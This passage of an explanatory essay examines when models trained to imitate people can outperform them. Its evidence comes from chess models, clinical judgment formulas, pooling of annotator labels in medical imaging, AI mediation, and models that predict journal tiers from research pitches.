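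The small size of the model trained on games up to 1500 seems to explain its result at least as well as the players' lack of diversity does. Training a larger model on the same games would help to settle the question. If the larger model played well above 1500, lack of diversity was not what held the small one back. Neither explanation undermines the gains of the other two models.

### Learning from whoever knows

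Voting works only when there are many answers to the same question and their errors cancel. On most subjects, non-experts share misconceptions, so a model needs another way to find the right answer. Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to transcend its sources. The first, skill denoising, is the voting described above. In skill selection, the model gives the answer of the people who know the subject. In skill generalisation, it combines knowledge from several people to answer a question that none of them could.

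Selection can let an imitator beat everyone it imitates when people aren't equally likely to answer every question. Suppose a test is half law and half medicine. A lawyer gets 90 percent of the law questions right and 50 percent of the medical ones, and a doctor does the reverse, so each scores 70 percent overall. If they write equally often about both subjects, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 also scores 70 percent. If the lawyer writes 80 percent of the legal text and the doctor writes 80 percent of the medical text, the imitator scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 percent on both halves, beating both of them without lowering the temperature. But if those shares are only 20 percent, the imitator scores 58 percent, worse than either.

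Abreu and colleagues prove that, for two experts a and b, this kind of transcendence requires

average over questions of [r(a) − r(b)] × [g(a) − g(b)] > 0

Here r is how well each expert does on a question, and g is each expert's share of the writing on that question. The condition requires that the better-informed expert tend to write more. This is necessary but not sufficient, because if the lawyer also knew more medicine than the doctor, the model could do no better than copy the lawyer on everything.

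The experiments use an invented world of about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, such as where a fictional person died. The names are made up, so the model cannot have learned the facts before. Simulated experts know some of the facts, have false beliefs about the rest, and write short paragraphs about what they believe.

In the denoising experiment, each of 100 experts knew 20 percent of the facts, but a model fine-tuned on their writing answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's. The model's success is less surprising than it sounds because, on a typical fact, about twenty experts agree on the truth, while the other eighty hold independent false beliefs spread over many possible names. Real misconceptions tend to vary much less.

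To test selection, they divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each expert only 1 or 10 percent of the total. The model was still almost perfectly accurate with enough experts, and it did better the more the experts kept to what they knew. But even the least careful experts wrote down only a fifth of the facts that came up on topics they knew nothing about. We don't know how closely the web resembles this.

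*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) had already given a similar explanation for why language models work so well. People tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer will sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on bugs, but also like an astrologer on astrology. If the people who write most about a subject are the least accurate, as with conspiracy theories, the model will be less accurate than the average person. Cunningham conjectures that if two people instead wrote about everything, the model would learn the average of their beliefs and do worse than each person on the questions that person knew.

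Institutions can help a model outperform the people it imitates, because many of them choose who answers each question. A journal sends a chemistry paper to chemists, and a hospital asks a radiologist to read a scan. A model that imitates the output of these institutions benefits from those choices. An institution that assigns work by seniority, regardless of expertise, would have the opposite effect.

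A model can also use clues about whose output it is imitating. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a chess model trained on games with both players' ratings placed before the moves. A user can then ask for a given strength by supplying the rating. A model trained without such labels can still learn to guess the players' strength. In Karvonen's work, a simple classifier reading the larger model's internal activity distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for the same test on an untrained model.

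This guessing can make a good imitator play badly. When Karvonen started games with twenty random moves, the model won only 16.7 percent of them against the weakest level of Stockfish. One explanation is that the random moves looked like beginners' play, so the model continued as a beginner would. Karvonen then added a pattern associated with skilled players to the model's internal activity, and it won 43.2 percent of these games. Imitation had kept the model from using some of the ability it already had. From the normal starting position, the same change raised the win rate only from 69.6 to 72.3 percent.

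If nobody has labelled the demonstrators by skill, developers can try to estimate how good each one is. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) does this for simulated robot control, with humans answering a limited number of questions to confirm which group of demonstrations is the good one. In a test where all the demonstrators were poor, its estimates were less accurate when there were fewer of them.

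### Answering questions that nobody could answer

Denoising and selection both depend on test situations resembling those in the training data. Imitators can fail badly when they don't. *KlaskTron-IL* trained a network on human play. The network learned to follow the ball, but a collision could push its peg into a position that never came up in the human games. The training data had no examples of how to recover, so the peg drifted to the wall.

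Sometimes, though, a model can work out what to do by combining what different people know. Cunningham demonstrates this with a small linear model, which we can illustrate with cooking. Two cooks both know that a stew takes 120 minutes. One has found that soaking the beans cuts this to 90 minutes, and the other that a pressure cooker cuts it to 50. Neither knows what the other found. A model that learns from both can calculate 90 + 50 − 120 = 20 minutes for doing both, which neither cook could have predicted.

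The answer is right only if the two savings add together, and in a real kitchen they might not. Cunningham's model assumes both that effects add and that the computer adds them. The cooks could also have found the answer by talking to each other, so the example shows how an imitator can beat every individual but not yet how it could beat a group that shares its knowledge.

Abreu and colleagues tested whether a language model does this. They asked questions that join two facts, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film received. The training data included all the individual facts, and 80,000 examples of joined facts where one expert knew both. In the test questions, no expert knew both facts, so one expert knew who wrote the film and a different expert knew about the award.

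The billion-parameter model answered 34 percent of these questions correctly. Guessing the most common answer of the right type scored 20 percent. The model knew almost all the single facts, so its problem was joining them. Rewording the single facts in more varied ways increased the score to 37 percent, but rewording the joined examples made no difference.

Letting the model write out the intermediate step helped much more. When it named the screenwriter before giving the award, its accuracy rose to over 60 percent. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalisation back into selection. Once the model has written the screenwriter's name, it only has to recall one fact that some expert knew.

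They also offer a theory of when a model should learn to combine facts. It could memorise every joined example separately, or it could memorise the single facts and a rule for joining them. If training favours the simpler solution, the model will learn the rule once

number of joined examples ≥ number of single facts + the cost of the joining rule

The experiment had 80,000 joined examples and about 54,500 single facts, so the condition holds unless the joining rule is very complex. Yet the model failed on about two thirds of the questions. The theory may describe which way training pushes the model, but here the push was too weak to produce a reliable rule.

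More recent work on chess also found only partial generalisation to situations missing from the data. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) includes models trained only on games in which nobody gives check, so they never saw a player respond to one. With 9.7 million parameters, such a model scored 0.45 on a measure of legal play, compared with 0.85 for a fully supervised model. With 64 million parameters, the scores were 0.51 and 0.91, so the gap was unchanged, though it narrowed on several other measures.

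Generalisation matters more than its modest results suggest, because it can reach a standard that the other two usually cannot. Cunningham's strictest definition of "superhuman" compares the model, on each question, with whoever does best on it. When the answers are fixed options, voting and selection can only choose an answer that somebody gave. Numerical estimates are an exception, since the average of several wrong guesses can be closer to the truth than any of them. Otherwise, to beat the best person, the model has to produce an answer that was not in its data.

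*Transcendence* does not claim to have found a model that discovers new skills. Neither do Abreu and colleagues, who say their framework does not capture "skill discovery". Combining two known facts about a film is useful, but a long way from inventing a new method of proof.

Cunningham describes two other ways an imitator might surpass the people it imitates. One is to use their tacit knowledge. People can often recognise a persuasive paragraph without being able to write one, so a model that has learned their judgments could search for the paragraph they would rate highest. But this search is optimisation, so the model is no longer purely imitating.

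A model may also beat the people it imitates by learning patterns they have missed. In 2023 Cunningham knew of no clear example, but offered a hypothetical one. Suppose a model learned from centuries of astronomical records written by people who had never worked out how the planets move. If a user asked where Venus would be on 16 June, it would answer as those people would have, and probably be wrong. But if the user gave it the start of a new entry, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it might fill in the correct position.

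## What happens when a model is trained on pooled expert judgments?

Psychologists were building models that beat the experts they imitated decades before anyone trained a chess network on human games. Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only each patient's 11 scores on a personality test. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, fitted a simple formula to each clinician's ratings:

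predicted rating = constant + w₁ × score 1 + ... + w₁₁ × score 11

The weights w were chosen to best reproduce that clinician's own ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses (psychotic or neurotic), so this was pure imitation. Psychologists call replacing an expert with such a formula judgmental bootstrapping.

Goldberg then checked the clinicians' and the formulas' predictions against the diagnoses. The table gives correlations, where 0 means a useless prediction and 1 a perfect one.

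| | Clinicians | Formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| All 29 pooled | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The formula was more accurate than the clinician it imitated in 25 of the 29 cases. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, 79 percent of the formulas were still more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. He measured accuracy against diagnoses from the patients' hospitals and clinics, which other clinicians had made independently of the 29.

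The average formula beat the average clinician but not the best one, and it did worse than the pooled ratings. The best formula beat everyone, but it was modeled on the clinician who ranked third, and Goldberg found no reliable way to identify it without already knowing the diagnoses.

### Why the formula wins

Clinicians get tired, bored and distracted, so they may rate the same test results differently on different days. A formula always gives the same answer. Goldberg used an equation that separates this inconsistency from the rest of a clinician's skill:

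clinician's accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Rs is the clinician's consistency, meaning how closely their ratings follow their own formula. Re is the accuracy of the best possible formula, and G is how closely the clinician's formula matches it. C covers any skill that this kind of formula misses, such as noticing that two scores mean something only in combination. The clinician's formula is perfectly consistent and has none of this extra skill, so its accuracy is G × Re.

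For the average clinician, G was 0.68 and Re was 0.46, which gives the formula an accuracy of 0.31. The clinician's consistency of 0.77 reduces this to 0.24, and the extra skill adds back a little under 0.05. The formula is more accurate because the clinician loses more through inconsistency than they gain from extra skill.

Pooling the 29 clinicians' ratings raised consistency to 0.89 because their individual lapses cancelled out. A formula fitted to the pooled ratings did slightly worse than the panel, because it had little inconsistency left to remove and still lost the extra skill. Imitation and pooling remove the same random errors (the denoising described in the previous section), so a model has less to gain from imitating a panel that has already averaged out most of its members' lapses.

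*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports a case where a formula beat a panel. An admissions committee at the University of Oregon rated applicants for graduate study in psychology, and the faculty rated the students again years later. The committee's average rating correlated 0.19 with the later ratings, compared with 0.25 for a formula that imitated the committee, though the committee's figure is based on only 23 students.

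Dawes also questions whether these formulas succeed by capturing the expert's policy. Formulas whose weights were random except for their sign, so that better grades always counted in an applicant's favour, had an average accuracy of 0.39, and formulas with equal weights averaged 0.48. Random weights did better than the experts' weights in three of five datasets and worse in the other two, while equal weights did better in all five. The experts' contribution seems to have been knowing which facts mattered and in which direction.

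An expert's final verdict can be worthless even when the observations behind it are good. Dawes describes doctors who examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, noted features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a formula that was based on the noted features and fitted to the survival times did. A model trained to imitate the doctors' ratings would have learned nothing useful about survival.

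### How large is the gain?

For real experts, the gain is close to zero. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 tasks in 78 papers. People's judgments had an average correlation of 0.55 with the truth, compared with 0.64 for the formulas that imitated them. The gain was 0.11 for novices but only 0.01 for experts. It was also smaller when people had to find the relevant facts themselves, when the facts overlapped, or when people had a chance to learn the task. Karelaia and Hogarth left out studies of pooled judgments, so these averages don't cover panels. They also calculated the formulas' accuracy from the equation above, and caution that only tests on new cases can establish it.

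*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) examined only tasks that resembled real decisions and gave people no feedback. The models did better than people in 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain of 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts. The gain was zero in four weather-forecasting tasks. Correcting for measurement error and similar problems raised the estimated overall gain from 0.07 to 0.23, though the corrected estimate used fewer studies.

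The best-known exception involved 43 bank loan officers, who judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. Dawes reports that the officers were right about 74 percent of the firms on average, and the formulas that imitated them about 72 percent. But several of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled them, 72 percent of the formulas beat the officers they imitated. A model can therefore do worse than the expert it imitates just because its inputs present the same facts in a less convenient form. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone did better than both the officers and their formulas, classifying 80 percent of the firms correctly.

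### Combining labels from many annotators

Machine-learning developers often pool their experts' answers before training. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes the majority vote as the most common baseline. A majority vote counts all annotators equally, which is a problem if some are much better than others.

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each annotator is without using any of the right answers. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each label the same 100 scans as healthy or diseased. All three agree on 34 scans. Ana disagrees with the other two on 18, Ben on 24 and Chloe on 24.

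The method can start by assuming that the majority is always right. On that assumption, Ana is right on 82 scans and Ben and Chloe on 76 each. It then uses these rates to reconsider every scan. If a, b and c are the three accuracies, and healthy and diseased scans are equally common, the chance that Ana is right when the other two disagree with her is

a(1 − b)(1 − c) / [a(1 − b)(1 − c) + (1 − a)bc]

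This comes to 31 percent, so the majority is still more likely to be right on those 18 scans, but it is no longer certain. The method uses these probabilities to recalculate everyone's accuracy, giving about 78 percent for Ana and 70 percent for the others, and then repeats both steps. By the sixth round, Ana is more likely to be right on the disputed scans than Ben and Chloe are. The accuracy estimates settle at 90 percent for Ana and 60 percent for each of the others, and Ana's chance of being right on the disputed scans reaches 80 percent.

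The evidence for this is how often the three agree. Ben and Chloe agree on only 52 scans, about as many as expected by chance, but each agrees with Ana on 58. If the final estimates are correct, Ana is right on about 90 scans and the majority on about 79, so the method does better than the majority by following her.

For each annotator, the full method estimates a table of how often they give each label for each true condition, rather than a single accuracy. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), which compares several ways of combining labels, calls this table a confusion matrix. It can show whether an annotator tends to miss disease or to report it when it is absent.

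The method still assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. If Ben and Chloe had trained at the same clinic and learned the same wrong rule, the method would count their frequent agreement as evidence of skill and give their labels more weight than Ana's, even with more scans.

Estimating reliability doesn't always improve on a simple majority vote. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) reports that models for recognising vehicles in Indian traffic did better when trained on majority labels than on labels from STAPLE, another method that estimates reliability. *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation* (2026) argues that merging labels in any way also loses information about real differences between experts. If two doctors draw the edge of a blurred tumour differently, a single merged outline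 hides the uncertainty about where the edge is.

### Learning from each doctor separately

In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) kept the doctors' labels separate. They worked on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors grade on a five-point scale from photographs of the retina. Two doctors gave the same photograph the same grade only 55.4 percent of the time, and a doctor regrading a photograph repeated the earlier grade 70.7 percent of the time.

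The training set had 126,522 photographs, most of which only a few doctors had graded. The team trained one network with 31 outputs. Thirty of them each predicted one doctor's grade, and the last represented all the doctors who had graded fewer than a thousand photographs. To grade a new photograph, the network predicted every doctor's grade and averaged the predictions.

A network trained in the ordinary way, on the doctors' average opinion, got 23.83 percent of test grades wrong. Modelling the doctors separately reduced this to 21.86 percent, and learning how much weight to give each doctor reduced it to 20.58 percent. Training the ordinary network on labels from a method like Dawid and Skene's barely helped, reducing the error only to 23.74 percent.

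A panel of three retinal specialists decided the correct grades for the test, and Guan and colleagues removed those specialists' grades from the training data. The network was therefore tested against the judgment of doctors it hadn't learned to imitate. But the study compares networks only with each other, so it doesn't establish whether any of them beat the average doctor, let alone the best one.

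The same team did show a network beating its teacher at reading handwritten digits, where the right answers are known. They replaced 80 percent of the training labels with random wrong ones, and the network still misread only 8.23 percent of new digits, compared with 1.01 percent when trained on correct labels. This is the easiest case, because the wrong labels were random. Even when a model can overcome random errors, it needs many more labels to do so. The team estimated that 60,000 of these labels were as useful as about 1,000 correct ones.

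### Learning from a panel's verdicts

A panel that discusses its disagreements can find mistakes that a majority vote misses. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retinal specialists graded photographs independently, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Their majority vote before discussion missed 11.9 percent of the cases they finally judged to be moderate or worse. The consensus also differed from a majority vote of three general ophthalmologists, and about a fifth of those differences came from artefacts such as dust on the lens, which can look like disease. Several voters may well make the same mistake about an artefact.

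Adjudication is slow, so the team used it for only 3,737 photographs. They trained the network on more than 1.6 million others with ordinary grades and used the adjudicated ones to choose its settings, such as the image resolution. The network therefore did not learn to imitate the panel directly.

The test used 1,813 new photographs that the panel had also adjudicated. The score was a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the panel and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

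| | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.84 |
| Individual ophthalmologists | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Majority of the ophthalmologists | 0.87 |
| Individual retinal specialists | 0.80 to 0.91 |

The network beat the average ophthalmologist and tied with the best one, but it did worse than the ophthalmologists' majority vote and the best specialist. The specialists' scores may be too high, because the answers treated as correct came from their own discussion.

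Krause and colleagues credit the adjudicated photographs with much of the improvement over an earlier network. That is plausible, but the new network also had more training data, sharper images and a newer design. They list training directly on adjudicated grades as future work.

More recent work suggests that labels experts agree on are good for training. In *GastroHUN an Endoscopy Dataset of Complete Systematic Screening Protocol for the Stomach* (2025), a network trained only on labels that a group of gastroenterologists agreed on scored 87.05 on F1, a measure that falls with both misses and false alarms. One trained on the best single annotator's labels scored 84.82, despite having more training examples. Part of the advantage may have come from leaving out confusing images, which a network used in a clinic would still have to read.

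A network trained on one expert's judgments can also agree more with a panel of experts than with that expert. *Fluid and White Matter Suppression contrasts MRI improves Deep Learning detection* (2025) trained networks on one expert's markings of brain lesions in multiple sclerosis. The best network had a median F1 of 0.615 against that expert's markings and 0.667 against a consensus of experts. We would expect this if the network had dropped some of the expert's personal errors, as Goldberg's formulas did. We would also need the expert's own score against the consensus to know whether the network did better than the expert.

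Google's retinopathy work has since reached ordinary clinics. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports on a random sample of 4,537 patients from a programme covering more than 600,000. The algorithm detected 97.0 percent of severe or worse cases and correctly cleared 96.4 percent of the other patients. It graded all the severe cases it missed as moderate rather than healthy. The study is good evidence that the algorithm is useful, but it doesn't compare the algorithm with doctors.

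### Can a model beat the panel that defines the truth?

If a test treats a panel's verdict as the truth, the panel is right by definition. A model can beat individual experts on such a test, but it can at most tie the panel. When the panel is wrong and the model is right, the test scores the model's answer as a mistake.

*A cell comparative multiple instance learning network guided by image quality assessment* (2026) reports an accuracy of 90.2 percent on cervical screening slides. The best of five cytopathologists, who specialise in examining cells, reached 80.4 percent. The model therefore beat the best individual expert, but because annotators had settled the labels by discussion, the result leaves open whether it beat a panel. The model detected 82.9 percent of positives and cleared 85.1 percent of negatives. In a yes-or-no test, overall accuracy would have to lie between those two figures,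 and 90.2 percent does not, so the two figures may be averages over several categories.

Matching the experts is a low standard when they often disagree with each other. In *Deep learning for multiclass tumor cell detection in histopathology slides* (2025), models matched or exceeded the agreement among five pathologists, whose average F1 against each other was only 0.42.

Some medical predictions can be checked against later events instead of expert opinion. *Neurologists-level interpretable CT-based deep neural network for prediction of hemorrhagic transformation* (2026) describes a model that predicts from a brain scan whether a stroke patient will later have bleeding in the brain. The model had an F1 of 78.9, compared with 43.9 to 66.3 for neurology specialists. Among the medical studies here, this is the clearest case of a model beating experts on an independent measure. But the model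 was trained to predict the bleeding itself, not a specialist's opinion, so the result isn't evidence that a model can surpass experts by imitating them.

### Statements that a whole group endorses

Political questions may have no correct answer to check against, so the goal can be a group's approval instead. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes a language model called the Habermas Machine, which helped small groups in the United Kingdom discuss subjects such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. Each member wrote an opinion, and the model drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support. The members criticised the draft, and the model revised it.

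Tessler and colleagues fine-tuned the model on human data, but they also trained a reward model to predict how people would rate a statement, aiming to maximise the group's approval. The final system optimises for that approval, so its results can't be credited to copying good mediators.

In experiments with 5,734 participants, Tessler and colleagues found that people preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after using the model, but not after only sharing opinions. The model's statements also featured dissenting views prominently, rather than just reporting what the majority thought.

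The model beat human mediators on average, but we can't infer from that how it would compare with the best mediator. The judges were the people whose approval it was meant to win, so there was no independent measure of truth. A group can unanimously endorse a false statement about the effects of the minimum wage.

Tessler and colleagues warn that AI mediation carries risks and needs safeguards to keep the debate fair and inclusive. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate. If people learn to understand each other partly by working out a compromise themselves, they could end up understanding each other less when a machine writes a good one for them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that there has been much speculation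 but relatively little empirical work on how well language models perform such tasks.

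## Can a model learn scientific judgment from the published record?

Nobody can look up whether a research idea is good before the research is done, but editors and referees still have to judge. Their decisions leave a record of which journals published which papers. Gong and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a model can learn to judge ideas from that record.

The team took published articles from eight social sciences and had a language model turn each one into a research pitch of 120 to 150 words. A pitch gives the question, the theory and the claimed contribution, but leaves out the findings, the authors and the journal. One pitch is about how listing video gaming on a résumé affects a job applicant's chances. Each pitch has a label (exceptional, strong, fair or limited) that depends only on the journal that published the article. In each field, the team fine-tuned three inexpensive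 models to predict the label, using between 2,094 and 5,593 labelled pitches.

The test pitches came from articles that appeared after June 2025, with equal numbers from each tier, so random guessing scores 25 percent. The table compares the best fine-tuned model in each field with the best model that had no such training.

| Field | Best fine-tuned model | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 85.5% | 33.5% |
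| Economics | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 55.0% | 30.0% |

In management, people also took the test. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members averaged 36.2 percent accuracy, and their majority vote reached 41.6 percent. A group of 174 junior researchers averaged 31.7 percent, and their majority vote reached 40.8 percent. Eleven frontier models (the most capable general models of March 2026) averaged 31.1 percent, and six of them never rated a pitch "limited".

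We can't tell whether the fine-tuned model also beat the best expert. One editor got every pitch right, but each editor rated only about eight.

### Probing the trained models

A fine-tuned model gives each label a probability, so its predictions can be sorted from most to least certain. Across all fields and models, the most confident tenth of predictions were right 94.6 percent of the time. The editors' confidence was not reliably related to their accuracy. Gong and colleagues propose using the models for triage, with people reviewing the uncertain cases. But a tenth of each test is only 12 to 20 pitches. In political science, even the most confident quarter of predictions were right only 58 to 72 percent of the time, depending on the model.

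Agreement between models is also not a reliable sign that a label is correct. Four models fine-tuned on management pitches gave the same label to 51 of the 120 test pitches, and 36 of those labels were correct. The team emphasises that the models were right on all 14 pitches from exceptional journals where they agreed. But they also agreed on a wrong label for 6 of 12 pitches from strong journals, and some of those wrong labels may have been "exceptional". The result for the 14 pitches therefore doesn't show how often a unanimous "exceptional" is right, which is what an editor would want to know.

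Next, the team cut the pitches to 40–60 words. The largest model, GPT-4.1, fell only from 55.0 to 49.2 percent, but a much smaller version fell from 57.5 to 33.3 percent. The small model had apparently learned details of the longer pitches that the short ones lacked.

A model trained on articles published between 2015 and 2020 scored 46.7 percent on the 2025 test, while the same model trained on recent data scored 58.3 percent. The model trained on older articles rated about 50 percent more pitches as exceptional than it should have, which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising standards at the top journals. It also had about 1,100 fewer training examples, which may explain part of the difference.

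Finally, Gong and colleagues used RL to train models that reason in writing before choosing a label. These reached 40.3 percent, well below direct fine-tuning. They think this kind of judgment is tacit, so putting it into words makes it worse. As evidence, they report that GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower across the eight fields with extended reasoning (31.2 percent) than without it (32.3 percent), though both scores are close to chance.

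The reward may have contributed to the problem. It gave 1 point for the right tier and 0.3 for an adjacent one, while the test gave no credit for near misses. Suppose a model thinks a pitch has a 40 percent chance of being exceptional, 30 percent of being strong and 30 percent of being fair. "Exceptional" is then the best answer on the test, but its average reward is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.49, while the average for "strong" is 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.51. The training therefore favoured answers in the middle, and a reward that matched the test might have worked better.

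### How can a model know journals better than their editors do?

Reviewers disagree a great deal. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which the retinopathy study used in a weighted form:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between people and is 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Gong and colleagues cite an analysis of 48 earlier studies of journal reviewing, in which the average kappa was 0.17. Among their own editors, it was 0.047. If the editors had used all four tiers equally often, a kappa of 0.047 would mean two of them agreed about 28.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

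Some of this disagreement is noise, which a model can average out as Goldberg's formulas did. The fine-tuned management models agreed with one another (kappas of 0.50 to 0.60) far more than the editors did. But the models all learned from the same labels, so their agreement doesn't make them right.

Some of the disagreement is probably real. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare pairs of research proposals. Some researchers disagreed about which proposal in a pair was better, for example when one was more original and the other more widely applicable. A model of the whole field's taste averages over such differences and may not match the taste of any researcher in the field.

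### Predicting a journal is not the same as recognising a good idea

This experiment scores models against the journals' decisions. A model that scores well has learned to predict those decisions, which it can do without being able to identify good ideas.

Suppose a journal considers 100 ideas, 50 of them on a fashionable topic, and half of the ideas on each topic are good. The journal publishes 40 of the fashionable ideas and 10 of the others, regardless of quality. A model that looks only at the topic predicts 80 of the 100 decisions correctly. A person who knows exactly which ideas are good, and predicts that the journal will publish those, gets only 50 right. Real journals are surely not this indifferent to quality, but any preference unrelated to quality makes the model better at predicting decisions than it would otherwise be, and the person worse.

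Gong and colleagues accept that their models may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant schools of thought. They also note that poor execution can put a good idea in a minor journal, so even a perfect judge of ideas would score below 100 percent. They consider the comparison fair because this noise affects people and models equally. That is true of random noise but not of a journal's consistent preferences, because the models could learn those from thousands of examples, while the editors were asked to judge the quality of the idea.

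The pattern of errors also suggests that the models were doing something different from the editors. On the 89 pitches where the editors' vote had a clear winner, a combination of two fine-tuned models was right on 56 and the editors were right on 37. Both were right on 24, close to the 23 or so we would expect if their successes were unrelated. A model that had learned a cleaner version of the editors' judgment should have done better on the pitches the editors got right than on the rest. But with only about three noisy votes per pitch, a real connection could be hard to see.

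One way to defend the inference is to say that good ideas are simply the ones qualified judges approve. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites David Hume's argument that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of such judges. If scientific taste is only agreement with that verdict, a model that predicts the verdict has it. This is more convincing for poetry than for science, where an idea that every reviewer liked can still fail when someone tries it.

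### Did the editors get a fair test?

The editors gave each pitch about three ratings, with four possible labels, so ties were common. Gong and colleagues left out the 31 tied pitches, which probably didn't lower the editors' accuracy, since the editors disagreed about those pitches. More votes would probably have helped the editors only a little. The junior researchers gave about 21 ratings per pitch, and their majority vote was right 40.8 percent of the time. When the team randomly cut these panels to the size of the editors' panels, accuracy fell to 36.1 percent. That drop of less than 5 percentage points is much smaller than the best model's lead over the editors, which was almost 18 points.

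A larger problem is that the editors had a description of each tier but no labelled examples, so they never learned where the boundaries were. Their agreement was 0.307 on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, much higher than their kappa of 0.047. They seem to have roughly agreed on which ideas were better but placed the boundaries between tiers differently.

The same thing happened with the models. Gong and colleagues gave some of them two management pitches at a time and asked which was better, so the boundaries between labels no longer mattered. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 76.0 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 84.3 percent after it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no training on journal tiers, managed 77.3 percent. The fine-tuned model therefore led by 7 or 8 points, compared with about 16 or more on the four-label test. So the training taught the model, in good part, where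 to draw the lines. Only models took the paired test. Results from the editors would give us a much better idea of whether the models' judgment is superior.

### Topic as a clue

A pitch can also reveal its journal through its subject. In economics, the exceptional tier consists of five general journals, while the two lower tiers include specialist journals on health economics, economic history, agriculture and insurance. The best economics model was right 97 percent of the time when it labelled a pitch fair and 91 percent when it chose limited, but only 64 percent when it chose exceptional and 48 percent when it chose strong. We would expect this pattern from a model that is good at recognising specialist subjects but much worse at identifying the best general papers.

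Psychology has the same weakness. Two of its four exceptional journals publish mainly reviews of earlier research, so a pitch for a review is a strong hint that it belongs in the exceptional tier. The limited tier includes journals on religion, on pregnancy and infancy, and on people's relationship with nature. Gong and colleagues suggest that psychology was the easiest field because its publishing conventions are the most standardised, but the journal list seems at least as likely an explanation.

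Their main reply to this kind of objection is that models without fine-tuning score close to chance. They argue that those models would have scored higher if surface cues gave away the tier. But a model can identify a pitch's topic without having the information that the researchers put the Journal of Environmental Psychology in the strong tier and Ecopsychology in the limited one. Fine-tuning supplies that information. The shortened pitches don't rule out this explanation either, because they keep their topics.

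The team also tried a prompt that named well-known lists of management journals. With this prompt, the frontier models often worked out which family of journals a pitch belonged to from its style and topic, so the pitches do contain such clues. But they still didn't catch up with the fine-tuned models, which is some evidence that topic alone doesn't explain the fine-tuned models' advantage in management.

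The models' skill mostly didn't carry over to neighbouring fields, as it should have if they had learned a general sense of what makes a good idea. The management version of GPT-4.1 averaged 37.9 percent on the other seven fields, and three smaller models averaged 32 to 33 percent. Management's result is probably the most trustworthy of the eight, since most of its 19 journals cover similar topics, and psychology's 85.5 percent is probably the least trustworthy.

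### Recommendations and citations

A better test would compare papers from the same journal. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Large language models for post-publication peer review*, using H1 Connect, a website where invited biomedical researchers recommend articles they admire. They collected 4,994 articles that at least three experts had recommended and 4,538 that none had recommended, all from the same issues of the same journals. The best fine-tuned model told the two groups apart more than 80 percent of the time. Neither the journal's prestige nor its usual subject can explain that result, although the experts may not have seen some of the articles without recommendations.

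The models did much worse at finer distinctions. They had to label 15,000 recommended articles as good, very good or exceptional, with a third of the articles in each category. No model labelled half of them correctly, though all could have scored 33 percent by guessing. Wu and colleagues conclude that models can help with rough screening but should not yet replace experts. The ratings were also less reliable in this task, because each came from a single expert and another might well have chosen differently. The low scores may reflect unreliable ratings as much as poor judgment by the models.

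Tong and colleagues used citations instead. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers, matching papers from the same field and period where one had many more citations than the other. They then used RL to train a model that read both titles and abstracts, reasoned in writing and picked a paper, rewarding it when it picked the more cited one. Its accuracy rose from 69.7 to 82.7 percent. So RL with written reasoning can improve this kind of judgment, at least with far more data and a reward that matches the test.

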